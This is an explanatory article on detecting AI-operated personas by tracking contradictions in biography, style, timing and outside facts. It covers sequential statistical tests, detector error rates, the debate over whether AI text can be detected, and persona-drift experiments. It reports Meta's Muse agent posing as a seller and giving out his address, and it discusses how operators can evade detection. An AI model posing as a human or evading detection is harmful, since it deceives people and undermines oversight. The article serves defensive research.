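# Detecting AI-operated personas through incoherence across long interactions

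## What an AI-operated persona is and where it could contradict itself

An AI-operated persona is an online account that passes for human although a language model writes most of its messages and often decides what to post. People who look for such accounts usually examine single messages or technical traces. Another approach is to check whether everything an account has posted over weeks or months is consistent. A real person's posts mostly agree with one another because they come from one life, while a model has to rely on notes to keep its posts consistent.

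One invented example is Ruth Pollard, an account that joins a local forum in Hull in March. Its profile describes a 58-year-old bus driver with nineteen years on the job, no children, and an early shift that starts at five. In March the posts are short, lower-case and mostly about potholes. In April Ruth mentions collecting a grandson from school. By early May the posts run to several neat paragraphs, and many appear at eight or nine on weekday mornings, when a driver on the early shift would be driving. On 14 May the account complains about sitting in traffic on a bridge that the council had closed the day before. At the end of the month, two other accounts, which describe themselves as a student and a shopkeeper, tell Ruth's story about a broken ticket machine and include the same wrong fare.

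Each oddity in this record has an ordinary explanation (the grandson may be a partner's), and a moderator who banned everyone with one such oddity would ban many real people. How strongly the oddities together suggest that an AI operates the account depends on how often real people's records look like this.

### Personas, sockpuppets and bots

A persona is the identity an account presents through its name, life history, opinions, writing style and habits. Every account has one, and an honest account's persona roughly matches the person who runs it. A sockpuppet is a false identity whose operator hides that they control it. Sockpuppets predate AI and do not require it. A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, whether or not it deceives anyone.

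Researchers use terms such as "bot" loosely. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that "bot" has no clear definition. It separates sybil bots, which are automated accounts with forged identities, from cyborgs, which a human runs at some times and software at others. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, define social bots as programs that mimic human interaction. A broader definition that doesn't require mimicry is more useful because it includes harmless bots. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites one example, RemindMeTweets, a now-defunct account that reminded people of a post after an interval they had chosen.

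An account starts to count as an AI-operated persona when a language model writes most of its messages and the account still claims to be a person. This point is around the middle of a scale of automation. At one end, a person writes every post and has a model tidy the grammar. With more automation, the person asks for drafts and picks one, or the model writes everything and the person only presses send. Agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a browser or an email account, go further and can carry a task through several steps. At the far end, an agent chooses the topics, writes the posts and answers the replies, while its operator checks in once a week or never.

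That boundary is unclear, which causes problems for research. In *Are You Human?*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) found that many of the people they recruited to answer test prompts were using a language model to do the task. Any collection of "human" accounts probably contains some text produced this way, so a detector trained on it learns partly from AI text labeled as human.

Automation alone is not deception either. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts their users connect (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Users of these products know they are using an AI agent, but the people and websites the agents deal with may not. An unsolicited email from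 September 2026 disclosed in its text that the sender was an AI agent (Kgomo, *When the Senders Are Machines*). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a digital signature to each of its web requests so that websites can recognise it (AI Agent Index, *ChatGPT Agent*). In one informal test, Muse clicked through a website like an ordinary visitor and did not identify itself as an agent (Loosemore, 2026, *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*).

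An AI agent can write messages as a real person, as happened in a keyboard sale in Toronto. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had activated Meta's Muse agent, which took over a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which retells a Guardian report, says that Muse agreed a price with a buyer and gave out Robb's address. When the buyer texted from outside the building, Muse answered "yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale, and the buyer believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. Meta was investigating in late September, and *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) says it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A flag on the account would have correctly identified AI-written messages that day, but it would not have been evidence that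 Robb did not exist.

### How a model keeps up a persona

A typical arrangement has five parts, and each can fail in its own way.

An AI-operated persona starts with a written character description, usually placed in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before any conversation. Setting one up takes very little effort. Gressel and colleagues wrote descriptions of a car salesman named Sam Shiftman and a rude tax agent named Smith, and all the models they tried in 2024, from five different developers, played both parts. But a description covers only a page or two, so it leaves out most of a person's life. If somebody asks Ruth which depot she started at, the model makes up a plausible one, and nothing in the description ensures that it will give the same answer in June. Many biographical contradictions would begin as improvised details that nobody wrote down.

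The second part is the context window, the text a model can use when writing its next message. It holds the character description, the current thread and perhaps some recent posts. A post from March that is outside the window does not affect what the account writes in May. Even with more text in the window, models are subject to persona drift, a gradual departure from the character in their instructions. Drift is one source of stylistic incoherence because it can change an account's tone and sentence length while every stated fact stays correct.

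To carry facts across sessions, an agent needs a memory store outside the model, either files or a database. The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which populated a small simulated world with 25 characters. According to *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023), the software records what the agent observes, retrieves the entries relevant to the current situation, has the model draw more general conclusions from them ("reflection"), makes a plan, and then acts. In the version that *The Internet of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, each entry records when it was created and last used, and the software selects entries by recency, importance and relevance. The model therefore works from only part of its past.

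Memory of this kind helps a great deal. In *Generative Agents*, judges rated how believable the characters' answers were, and the full design scored 29.89. The score fell to 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 without reflection, planning or memory. Answers that paid human workers wrote for the same characters scored 22.95, below the full design, so a machine-run character won't necessarily look worse than one a person makes up. But being believable in an interview doesn't guarantee consistency over three months, and even the agents with complete memory sometimes failed to retrieve the right entry or embellished what they retrieved.

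So the store can fail because the agent never saved a fact, or saved it and did not find it again, or found it and added to it. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the fading of older and less relevant entries as a human-like strength of the design. For a false persona it is also a risk, because such a ranking drops details like a grandson who was mentioned once in April. Facts also go out of date. ChatGPT's original saved memories of 2024 never updated themselves, according to a blog post by the agency Digital Applied (2026), so a note about a trip in July would have read the same in October. According to the same post, OpenAI's newer system continuously revises what it has stored in the background, which should make outdated facts rarer.

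The scheduler is the program that decides when the model runs, which may be at set hours, at varying intervals, or whenever somebody replies. Research designs can be fairly elaborate. The planning module in *The Internet of Large Language Models*, for example, gives each future activity a place, a start time and a duration, and adjusts the plan as circumstances change. With a simpler scheduler, a persona that claims to be a bus driver may post at times when it is supposedly driving. If the scheduler doesn't pass the time to the model, the account may also write "good morning" at four in the afternoon.

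The last part is the human supervisor. In consumer products such as OpenAI's Dots, a user gives the agent a goal and limits, and the agent works in the background and contacts the user when it needs something (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). For its workspace agents, OpenAI lets the owner require approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email. The operator of a false persona could supervise it in the same way. Supervision removes some errors but introduces others. When the operator takes over for an evening, the persona has a different writer. If the operator approves posts only during office hours, their timing may follow the operator's working day rather than Ruth's. If an operator gives thirty accounts nearly the same brief, they will probably resemble one another.

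None of these parts necessarily checks the persona's claims against the world. "Yep I'm here!" is a natural reply to someone who has just written that they have arrived, so a model could write it with no information about where Robb was. The reply was false because Robb was elsewhere. A persona's claims can therefore conflict with outside records even when its description, memory and schedule all agree.

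### Five kinds of incoherence, and their innocent causes

Incoherence, as a technical term, means a mismatch between an account's statements or actions at different times, or between its claims and independent records.

Biographical incoherence is contradiction about the facts of a life, such as Ruth having a grandson but no children. Real people also contradict themselves this way, because they misremember the year they moved house, blur details to protect their privacy, or share an account with a partner. Changed opinions count too, but they are much weaker evidence than a changed fact such as a place of birth, since many people change their minds about things like a bus lane.

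Stylistic incoherence is a change in writing habits, for instance from Ruth's lower-case fragments in March to her tidy paragraphs in May. Stylometry, which measures writing habits to tell authors apart, can quantify such a change but cannot identify its cause. The cause might be a new phone, an illness, a relative who types on someone's behalf, or a grammar checker. Translation tools are a particular worry because they would concentrate false alarms on people writing in a second language.

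Temporal incoherence is a mismatch between a persona's hours of activity and the life it describes. For example, Ruth posts during her shift. A real driver could appear to do the same, because drivers swap shifts, go on sick leave and travel, and some people schedule their posts the night before.

The closed bridge is a mismatch between a claim and an outside record. When the record is reliable, this can be the hardest kind of contradiction to explain away, although people do get the day wrong, or post on Thursday about something that happened on Tuesday. A human sockpuppeteer who has never been to Hull would make the same mistake, so the contradiction is evidence that Ruth's life is invented, but more evidence is needed to show that a model invented it. The same limit applies to biographical contradictions.

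Finally, accounts that should be independent may not be. For example, three strangers may tell the same story with the same wrong fare. If the accounts share an operator and hide it, platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Language models let one operator run a large group of such accounts, sometimes called a swarm, with little labour. But the three may also have read the story, with the wrong fare, in the same local newsletter. Friends also repeat each other, and campaign groups hand out template letters.

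### From copied text to language models

Older bots ran on fixed scripts and rules, as Xiong and colleagues recount, and many posted the same text repeatedly. A search for identical sentences across accounts could catch many of them. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeat an older estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots. They describe how newer bots, driven by language models, adapt their wording and behaviour to pass as people. A hundred accounts can now make the same point in a hundred different wordings, so a search for duplicates finds nothing. In 2024, Gressel and colleagues expected that any method relying on how a text looks would eventually fail, and proposed giving the suspected account challenges instead. Some of these, such as counting the letters in a word, relied on weaknesses of the models of that year. Investigators can also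 look for contradictions in an account's history, because a post from May can contradict one from March even if both sound human.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Suppose the forum in Hull has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are AI-operated and 900 belong to people. A detector flags 80 of the AI-operated accounts and 45 of the human ones. Its true positive rate, the share of AI-operated accounts that it catches, is 80 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags, is 5 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are AI-operated, is 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. More than a third of the flagged accounts therefore belong to people, even though the detector wrongly flags only one person in twenty. Precision gets worse as AI-operated accounts become rarer.

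Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be very misleading. A detector that never flags anyone would classify 900 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, for an accuracy of 90 percent. In their review, Xiong and colleagues found reported accuracies above 98 percent under controlled conditions, and elsewhere in the literature evasion rates of up to 29.6 percent for bots that use language models. An evasion rate is the share of bots that a detector misses, so 29.6 percent corresponds to a true positive rate of about 70 percent. Neither figure measures how many people the detectors wrongly flagged. Missed accounts allow the harm to grow, as the same review notes, and false accusations erode users' trust.

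Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked AI-operated account scores higher than a randomly picked human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every AI-operated account scores higher than every human one. Two detectors with the same AUC can still differ a good deal in how many AI-operated accounts they catch at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and that figure is more useful than the AUC to a platform that suspends the accounts it flags.

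## How weak inconsistencies add up, and when they do not

No single oddity in Ruth Pollard's posts proves much, but statisticians have a precise method for combining weak evidence. Under the right conditions, a few hundred observations that are almost useless individually can together establish who runs an account, though real accounts fail to meet several of those conditions.

### Adding up the evidence

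The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the account is AI-operated divided by its probability if a person runs the account. Suppose AI-operated personas contradict themselves on 5 percent of checked facts, and people on 2 percent. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is weak evidence that the account is AI-operated. A consistent fact has a ratio of 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, which is very weak evidence that a person runs it.

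When observations are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which works as a running score:

score = ln(ratio of observation 1) + ln(ratio of observation 2) + …

Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours AI operation and negative if it favours a person. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the odds of AI operation by about 2.7.

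The statistician Abraham Wald turned this running score into a sequential test in the 1940s. The investigator updates the score after every observation and compares it with two limits. If the score reaches the upper limit, the investigator flags the account; if it reaches the lower limit, the investigator clears it. Otherwise the investigator keeps watching, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance. To keep the false positive rate near α and the miss rate near β, the upper limit should be about ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower about ln(β/(1 − α)). For a false positive rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, the limits are 4.5 and −2.3. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

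How long the test takes depends on how much an average observation adds to the score of an account that really is AI-operated. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. For a yes-or-no observation that occurs at rate p in AI-operated accounts and rate q in human ones,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is zero only when the two rates are equal. The average number of observations the test will take is approximately the evidence needed divided by D.

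### A worked example with invented rates

We again use the invented rates of 2 percent for people and 5 percent for personas, and assume that 1 percent of accounts are AI-operated. A checkable fact, such as Ruth's shift or the closed bridge, is any statement that somebody can compare with an earlier post or an outside record.

Before any checking, the odds that an account is AI-operated are 1 to 99. To reach 90 percent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence has to multiply those odds by 99 × 9 = 891, which is about 6.8 nats. Each contradiction adds 0.92 nats and each consistent fact subtracts 0.03, so about thirty consistent facts cancel one contradiction. A fact from a persona adds 0.0163 nats on average, so reaching 6.8 nats takes roughly 420 facts. Over that many facts, the persona contradicts itself about 21 times and a typical person about 8 times.

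If Ruth's posts contain two checkable facts a day, collecting 420 facts takes seven months. The 420 is an average, with a standard deviation of about 260 facts, so a test could flag one persona in ten weeks and another after more than a year. Other kinds of incoherence can add to the same score. If style and posting hours together added 3.5 nats, about 200 checked facts would be enough.

The result is very sensitive to the persona's rate of contradiction:

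| Persona's rate (people: 2%) | A contradiction adds | A consistent fact adds | Average per fact, in nats | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.92 | −0.031 | 0.0163 | about 420 |
| 3% | +0.41 | −0.010 | 0.0022 | about 3,100 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number suffices |
| 0.5% | −1.39 | +0.015 | 0.0082 | about 830 |

If the persona's contradiction rate falls to 3 percent, the gap between persona and person shrinks to a third, and the number of facts needed to detect the persona rises more than sevenfold, to 3,100. At two facts a day, collecting that many takes over four years. At 2 percent, the persona contradicts itself exactly as often as people do, so watching for contradictions doesn't help detect it.

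If the persona's notes improve further and its contradiction rate drops to 0.5 percent, detection becomes possible again because the persona is now more consistent than a person would be. Over 830 facts, a person would produce about 17 contradictions and this persona about 4. The evidence now comes from the facts that agree, and an account that never contradicted itself would provide the necessary 6.8 nats after about 340 facts.

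The absence of inconsistencies, however, builds up slowly as evidence. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) compare a source that never produces an event with one that produces it with a small probability ε. If the source that sometimes produces the event is the rare one, an investigator needs a number of observations proportional to 1/ε, since a single occurrence rules out the alternative. If the source that never produces it is the rare one, the number is proportional to ln(1/α)/ε, where α is now the rare source's share of all cases. With ε at 2 percent and α at 1 percent, the two expressions come to 50 and 230. Picking out a flawless persona among slightly careless people therefore takes several times as long as picking out a slightly careless persona among flawless people.

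An investigator also has to look specifically for excessive consistency, because a score tuned to personas that contradict themselves 5 percent of the time will drift downward for any account with a rate below about 3.3 percent. An investigator relying on that score would usually clear the 3 percent persona, and would clear the 0.5 percent persona faster than a typical person. A platform could run a second score for unusually consistent accounts, but that score would produce its own false alarms among careful people.

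### The dispute over whether detection is possible

In 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether anyone can reliably detect AI text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

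The derivation is short. A detector flags some set of texts. The probability that a machine text falls in that set can exceed the probability that a human text does by TV at most, so the true positive rate is never higher than the false positive rate plus TV. Plotting the best curve this rule allows and taking the area under it gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. To catch 90 percent of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89.

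The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as models improve, and the evidence for that is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV fell with model size in two tests, one on a toy dataset of three-token sequences and the other on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five classes and compared sequences of classes. These results are weak evidence about current models, and neither test measured whether a life story is consistent.

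Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound looks far less discouraging once a detector can use many samples. Their motivating example is a Twitter account, from which an investigator can collect a great many posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between a set of n human posts and a set of n machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, and the ceiling on AUC rises with it. The best detector is the likelihood-ratio test. By their formula, reaching an AUC of A takes a number of samples on the order of

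(1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − A)),

where δ is the TV for a single sample. Halving δ quadruples the requirement. Detection fails for good only if δ is zero, meaning that the two distributions coincide. The formula is best read as a worst case, since in the example from Pensia and colleagues δ equals ε and the requirement can grow only as 1/ε.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different amounts of evidence. In the worked example, one fact from a 5 percent persona has a TV of 0.03, so no detector that sees a single fact can have an AUC above 0.53. For 420 facts, the TV is about 0.91 and the ceiling is above 0.99. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), which restates the impossibility argument, includes Pinsker's inequality, by which TV is at most the square root of D/2. Because D adds up over independent observations, the inequality also sets a minimum number of facts that any detector needs to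 reach a given accuracy. With the invented rates, no detector could catch 90 percent of personas at a false positive rate of 1 percent from fewer than about 130 facts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, and the results moved in the direction the theory predicts. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered a detector's performance by about 15 percent, but the detector still did better on longer texts. The material was mostly news and encyclopedia passages with machine continuations, so the experiments did not test the Twitter case that motivated the theorem.

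The theorem's simplest version also leaves out contradictions between posts, which matter a great deal for detecting personas. It treats posts as independent draws, so if single posts are indistinguishable from human ones, a thousand of them are too. But if an account mentions its age every month, each time picking a new age at random from those of real users, it could appear to age twenty years between April and May. Each post would still look ordinary on its own, and δ would be zero. An account's history can therefore reveal a persona even when no single message could.

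### What later work added

A machine text may also contain many sentences that give no evidence either way. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, point to stock sentences such as "Thank you for your letter", which people and models both write. In their extension of the sample-size theorem, if a share α of the machine's sentences is human-like, the leading term of the required amount of text grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². That means four times as much text if half the sentences are human-like, and 25 times as much if 80 percent are. They found exact matches between human and machine sentences in all four of their datasets, though generally few. The share could be much higher on a forum where many replies amount to "thanks" or "same here".

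If a moderator runs an ordinary detector on each new post and bans the account the first time one is flagged, the risk of banning a human grows with every post. A detector that correctly classifies 99 percent of human posts has a 63 percent chance of wrongly flagging a given person at least once in 100 independent posts, and that chance approaches certainty as the person keeps posting. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

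Their algorithm starts with an imaginary stake of 1. At each step it uses an existing detector to score one new text from the suspected source and one text from a pool of human writing, and it bets part of the stake on a difference between the two. If the source's average score matches the pool's, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An investigator who flags the source only when the stake reaches 1/α can therefore check the stake after every post and stop at any time without raising the false positive rate above α. Unlike Wald's test, this one does not require a known contradiction rate or any other exact model of how machines write.

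Chen and Wang tested it on news about the 2024 Olympics, using genuine articles and articles by three Google models. With ideal settings supplied by the researchers, the best versions identified a machine source after about 100 texts. When the algorithm had to estimate its settings from the first few texts, most versions that used one of the two scoring models needed about 300, and some other versions exceeded the chosen false positive rate. An active account could realistically have a few hundred posts, but a post is far shorter than a news article. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) points out that the method also needs a suitable pool of human text and a good scoring function.

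### Correlated evidence, unusual people and adaptive operators

These calculations become unreliable if they count one inconsistency many times. Suppose Ruth is a real person who once wrote "no children" to keep strangers from prying, and has since mentioned her grandson in eight posts. A program that scores each mention as a new contradiction adds 8 × 0.92 ≈ 7.3 nats, enough to flag her. It should count one contradiction and add only 0.92 nats. Different kinds of signals can overlap in the same way, since an illness may change someone's writing style and posting hours in the same week.

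Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples, adding terms that grow with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. A standard rule from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the effect. If facts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective number of facts is the actual number divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The worked example would then need nearly 1,200 facts instead of 420.

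Differences between people are a more lasting problem, because more data cannot solve it. Suppose that 90 percent of people contradict themselves on 1.7 percent of facts, and the other 10 percent, who are forgetful or share an account with a partner, do so on 5 percent. The average is still 2 percent. After years of observation, an investigator can be certain that an account has a rate of 5 percent. But for every AI-operated persona with that rate there are about ten people with the same rate, so the probability that a model runs the account stays at only 9 percent however long the investigator watches. For that probability to reach 90 percent, no more than about one person in 891 could be that inconsistent. Excessive consistency has the same problem as evidence of AI operation if some people are very careful about what they write.

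Human baselines for writing style are unstable too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that disagree on whether human or machine text has the more varied vocabulary, and links the disagreement to which people each study used for comparison. Chen and Wang allow for differences between writers by setting a margin within which the average scores of two human sources can differ without the test counting the difference as evidence. Under their ideal settings, the margin is the actual difference between their two human news sources. A platform would have to choose the margin without knowing how far its most unusual honest users are from the average, and a larger margin protects those users but slows detection.

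Accounts can also change hands. After a person has run an account through 1,000 checked facts, its score has fallen to about −12 nats on average. If a model then takes over, the score takes about 1,160 more facts to reach 6.8. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, published by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, shortens this delay by never letting the score fall below zero. A takeover is then detected after about 420 facts or somewhat fewer. But because the score keeps restarting from zero, every human account will set off a false alarm if it is watched for long enough.

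The operator may also change tactics after learning what investigators look for. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested this with text that a model had adapted to resemble particular human authors. None of their detectors could reliably tell a single adapted text from human writing, but the difference became detectable as the detectors averaged over more texts from the same source. Five texts were enough for an older adaptation method, while the researchers' own method evaded detection up to 50 texts on Reddit but only about five on blogs. They recommend judging sources such as accounts by several writing samples rather than one document. These results fairly directly confirm the argument for using many samples, at least for operators who adapt once and then keep the same method.

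The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues assumes two fixed distributions, but an operator can change how a persona writes. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rewriting can bring machine text as close as desired to a chosen human's writing, given enough examples and some strong conditions on how the rewriting works. The result is theoretical, and the conditions may be hard to meet for long texts. If they hold, δ shrinks while the investigator is still collecting posts, and the required number of samples grows beyond what the investigator can collect.

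That proof, however, covers only changes in wording that preserve a post's meaning, so a rewritten post about a grandson is still about a grandson. Removing biographical contradictions requires better records of what the persona has claimed, and an operator who removes too many ends up with the 0.5 percent persona. The operator is safest when the persona contradicts itself as often as people do, but can only aim for that rate by knowing what it is.

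### Rare personas and millions of accounts

Precision falls much further when AI-operated accounts are rarer than the Hull forum's one in ten. On a platform with a million accounts, 1 percent of them AI-operated, a detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 personas. It would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 people, so its precision would be 9,000/58,500, or about 15 percent. A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, but 90 percent confidence that a flagged account is AI-operated requires a ratio of 891. To reach that ratio with the same true positive rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

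Even after long observation, most flagged accounts can belong to people. Suppose the platform checks 420 facts per account, with the invented contradiction rates of 5 percent for personas and 2 percent for people, and flags every account with at least 14 contradictions. This rule catches 96 percent of the personas and wrongly flags 4.6 percent of people. Although the theoretical ceiling on AUC is above 0.99, only about 17 percent of the flagged accounts are AI-operated. Raising the cut-off to 21 contradictions reduces false accusations to roughly one person in 6,700 but misses nearly half of the personas.

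This arithmetic may explain an embarrassing result in research on social bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots using Botometer, an automated detection tool. They did not find a single social bot, and they concluded that such studies had in effect investigated false positives. A human inspector can miss a persona that passes for a person, but if the tool had high precision, hundreds of flagged accounts should have included at least some obvious bots.

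A second flag helps if its errors are independent of the first flag's errors. Two independent flags with a likelihood ratio of 18 each have a combined ratio of 324, so the second would raise the probability that a persona is AI-operated from 15 to 77 percent. If both detectors tend to misclassify people writing in a second language, the second flag would add little evidence about those users, who most need protection. Running more checks can also lead to more wrongful bans when any one flag is enough for a ban. If a platform tests separately for each of the five kinds of incoherence, with a false positive rate of 5 percent per test and independent errors, it will flag 23 percent of its human users.

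Wald's approach handles large numbers better, provided its assumptions hold. If a platform flags accounts only when the score reaches 6.8 nats, it will flag at most one person in 891, however long it watches. Among a million accounts, that is up to about 1,100 people, against 10,000 personas if 1 percent of accounts are AI-operated, which gives a precision of about 90 percent. But the 1 percent is a guess. If the true share is 0.1 percent, the same threshold flags only 1,000 personas and about as many people as before, and precision can fall to 47 percent.

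Some statistical methods directly limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. A rate of 10 percent corresponds to an average precision of 90 percent. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) applies one such method, with a target of 10 percent, to pools of 1,000 streams of text, 200 of which carry a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes). This setting is much easier than a forum because one stream in five is a positive case and the watermark's design fixes exactly how the test statistic behaves when no watermark is present. For contradictions in life stories, somebody would have to measure the baseline among real people accurately enough to know how inconsistent the most inconsistent person in a thousand is.

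## Experiments on how well models keep a persona in long conversations

The contradiction rates in the worked example were invented. The closest available measurements come from controlled experiments in which researchers give a model a character, let it talk for tens or hundreds of turns, and track how far its replies depart from the description. Nearly all find persona drift, although its size varies greatly between models, characters and topics. Most measure tone, attitudes or personality, so they are more relevant to why Ruth's lower-case fragments turned into tidy paragraphs than to why she later claimed to have a grandson.

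### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. They wrote 100 prompts, some asking for a language, a character or an answer format, and others giving the chatbot facts to remember. Each conversation lasted eight rounds, with one message from each side per round. To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers went back to that round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer from 0 to 1 with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

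Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, so a French-speaking chatbot paired with a relentlessly joyful one would tend to become less French and more joyful. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now several generations old, but the method of returning to a point in a conversation and asking a test question there is still common.

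### A hundred rounds with and without a persona

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran 102-round conversations with seven models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the vampire Lestat, and each model also went through the same conversations without a persona. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character's life, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day sightseeing plan for Lyon. A separate model rated every reply on its fit with the character's background, its style, and whether it stayed in role.

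All three ratings fell. In the conversations made up of requests, they were significantly lower from round 7 and did not recover, while in the interviews the decline became significant only in the last rounds. After 102 rounds of interview, one model playing Lestat answered a question about crack cocaine by saying that it was programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant. The conversations always fit within the context window, so the models had the character description available throughout. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

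On a personality questionnaire, the characters drifted from their intended traits towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the persona-free model's, and found 41 percent fewer by the final round. An investigator who knows how a model usually writes could look for drift towards that style without seeing the character description.

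The rate of drift depends heavily on the model. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and replayed them to three models with no persona, with instructions to be sarcastic, and with instructions to be cold and impersonal, producing 90,000 replies. Another model, calibrated on human ratings, scored each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as rudeness and empathy. Because the user messages were the same each time, the researchers could measure how far each persona was from the same model's default behaviour at the same point in the script.

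| Model | Sarcastic persona: distance from default, early → late | Cold persona: distance from default, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60 percent of their sarcasm by this measure, while Gemini lost 4 percent. The cold persona warmed by 15 to 28 percent in all three models. The sarcastic persona's drift also depended on the topic. Over 100 turns, it moved 0.67 points towards the default in conversations about entertainment and 1.55 points in those about money, medicine or mental health. A detector therefore can't use one rate of drift for all AI-operated personas.

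### What a persona reports about itself and how it behaves

A model may still describe its persona correctly after it has largely stopped acting like that persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with weak, moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD. Psychologists have matching ADHD questionnaires for patients and observers. Each persona talked to a neutral listener, in a total of 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the persona filled in the questionnaire about itself, and three other models that had not seen its description rated its behaviour.

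Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of personas with strong symptoms changed by only 0.2 points on the 36-point scale, while observers' ratings of them fell by 3.5. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For moderate symptoms, the self-reports did not change and the ratings fell by 2.4. Scores for weak symptoms or no persona hardly changed, presumably because they were low to begin with. Similarly, Ruth might still correctly answer a question about her job long after her posts had stopped sounding like a bus driver's, which matters for the experiments that interrogate personas.

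*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, found a much steeper decline in newer models. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models in conversations of 28 turns. On a 54-point scale of observed symptoms, personas without any reminder scored 27.5 after turn 4 and 7.6 after turn 28. This doesn't establish that newer models drift more, because the observers rated only the latest four turns. In the earlier experiment, they rated everything the persona had written so far, so strong symptoms in early turns would have raised the later scores there.

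Neither experiment had real students talk about their day for comparison. A student with ADHD might also mention fewer symptoms after half an hour, having already told the obvious stories about lost homework. Part of the measured decline could therefore happen in any long conversation.

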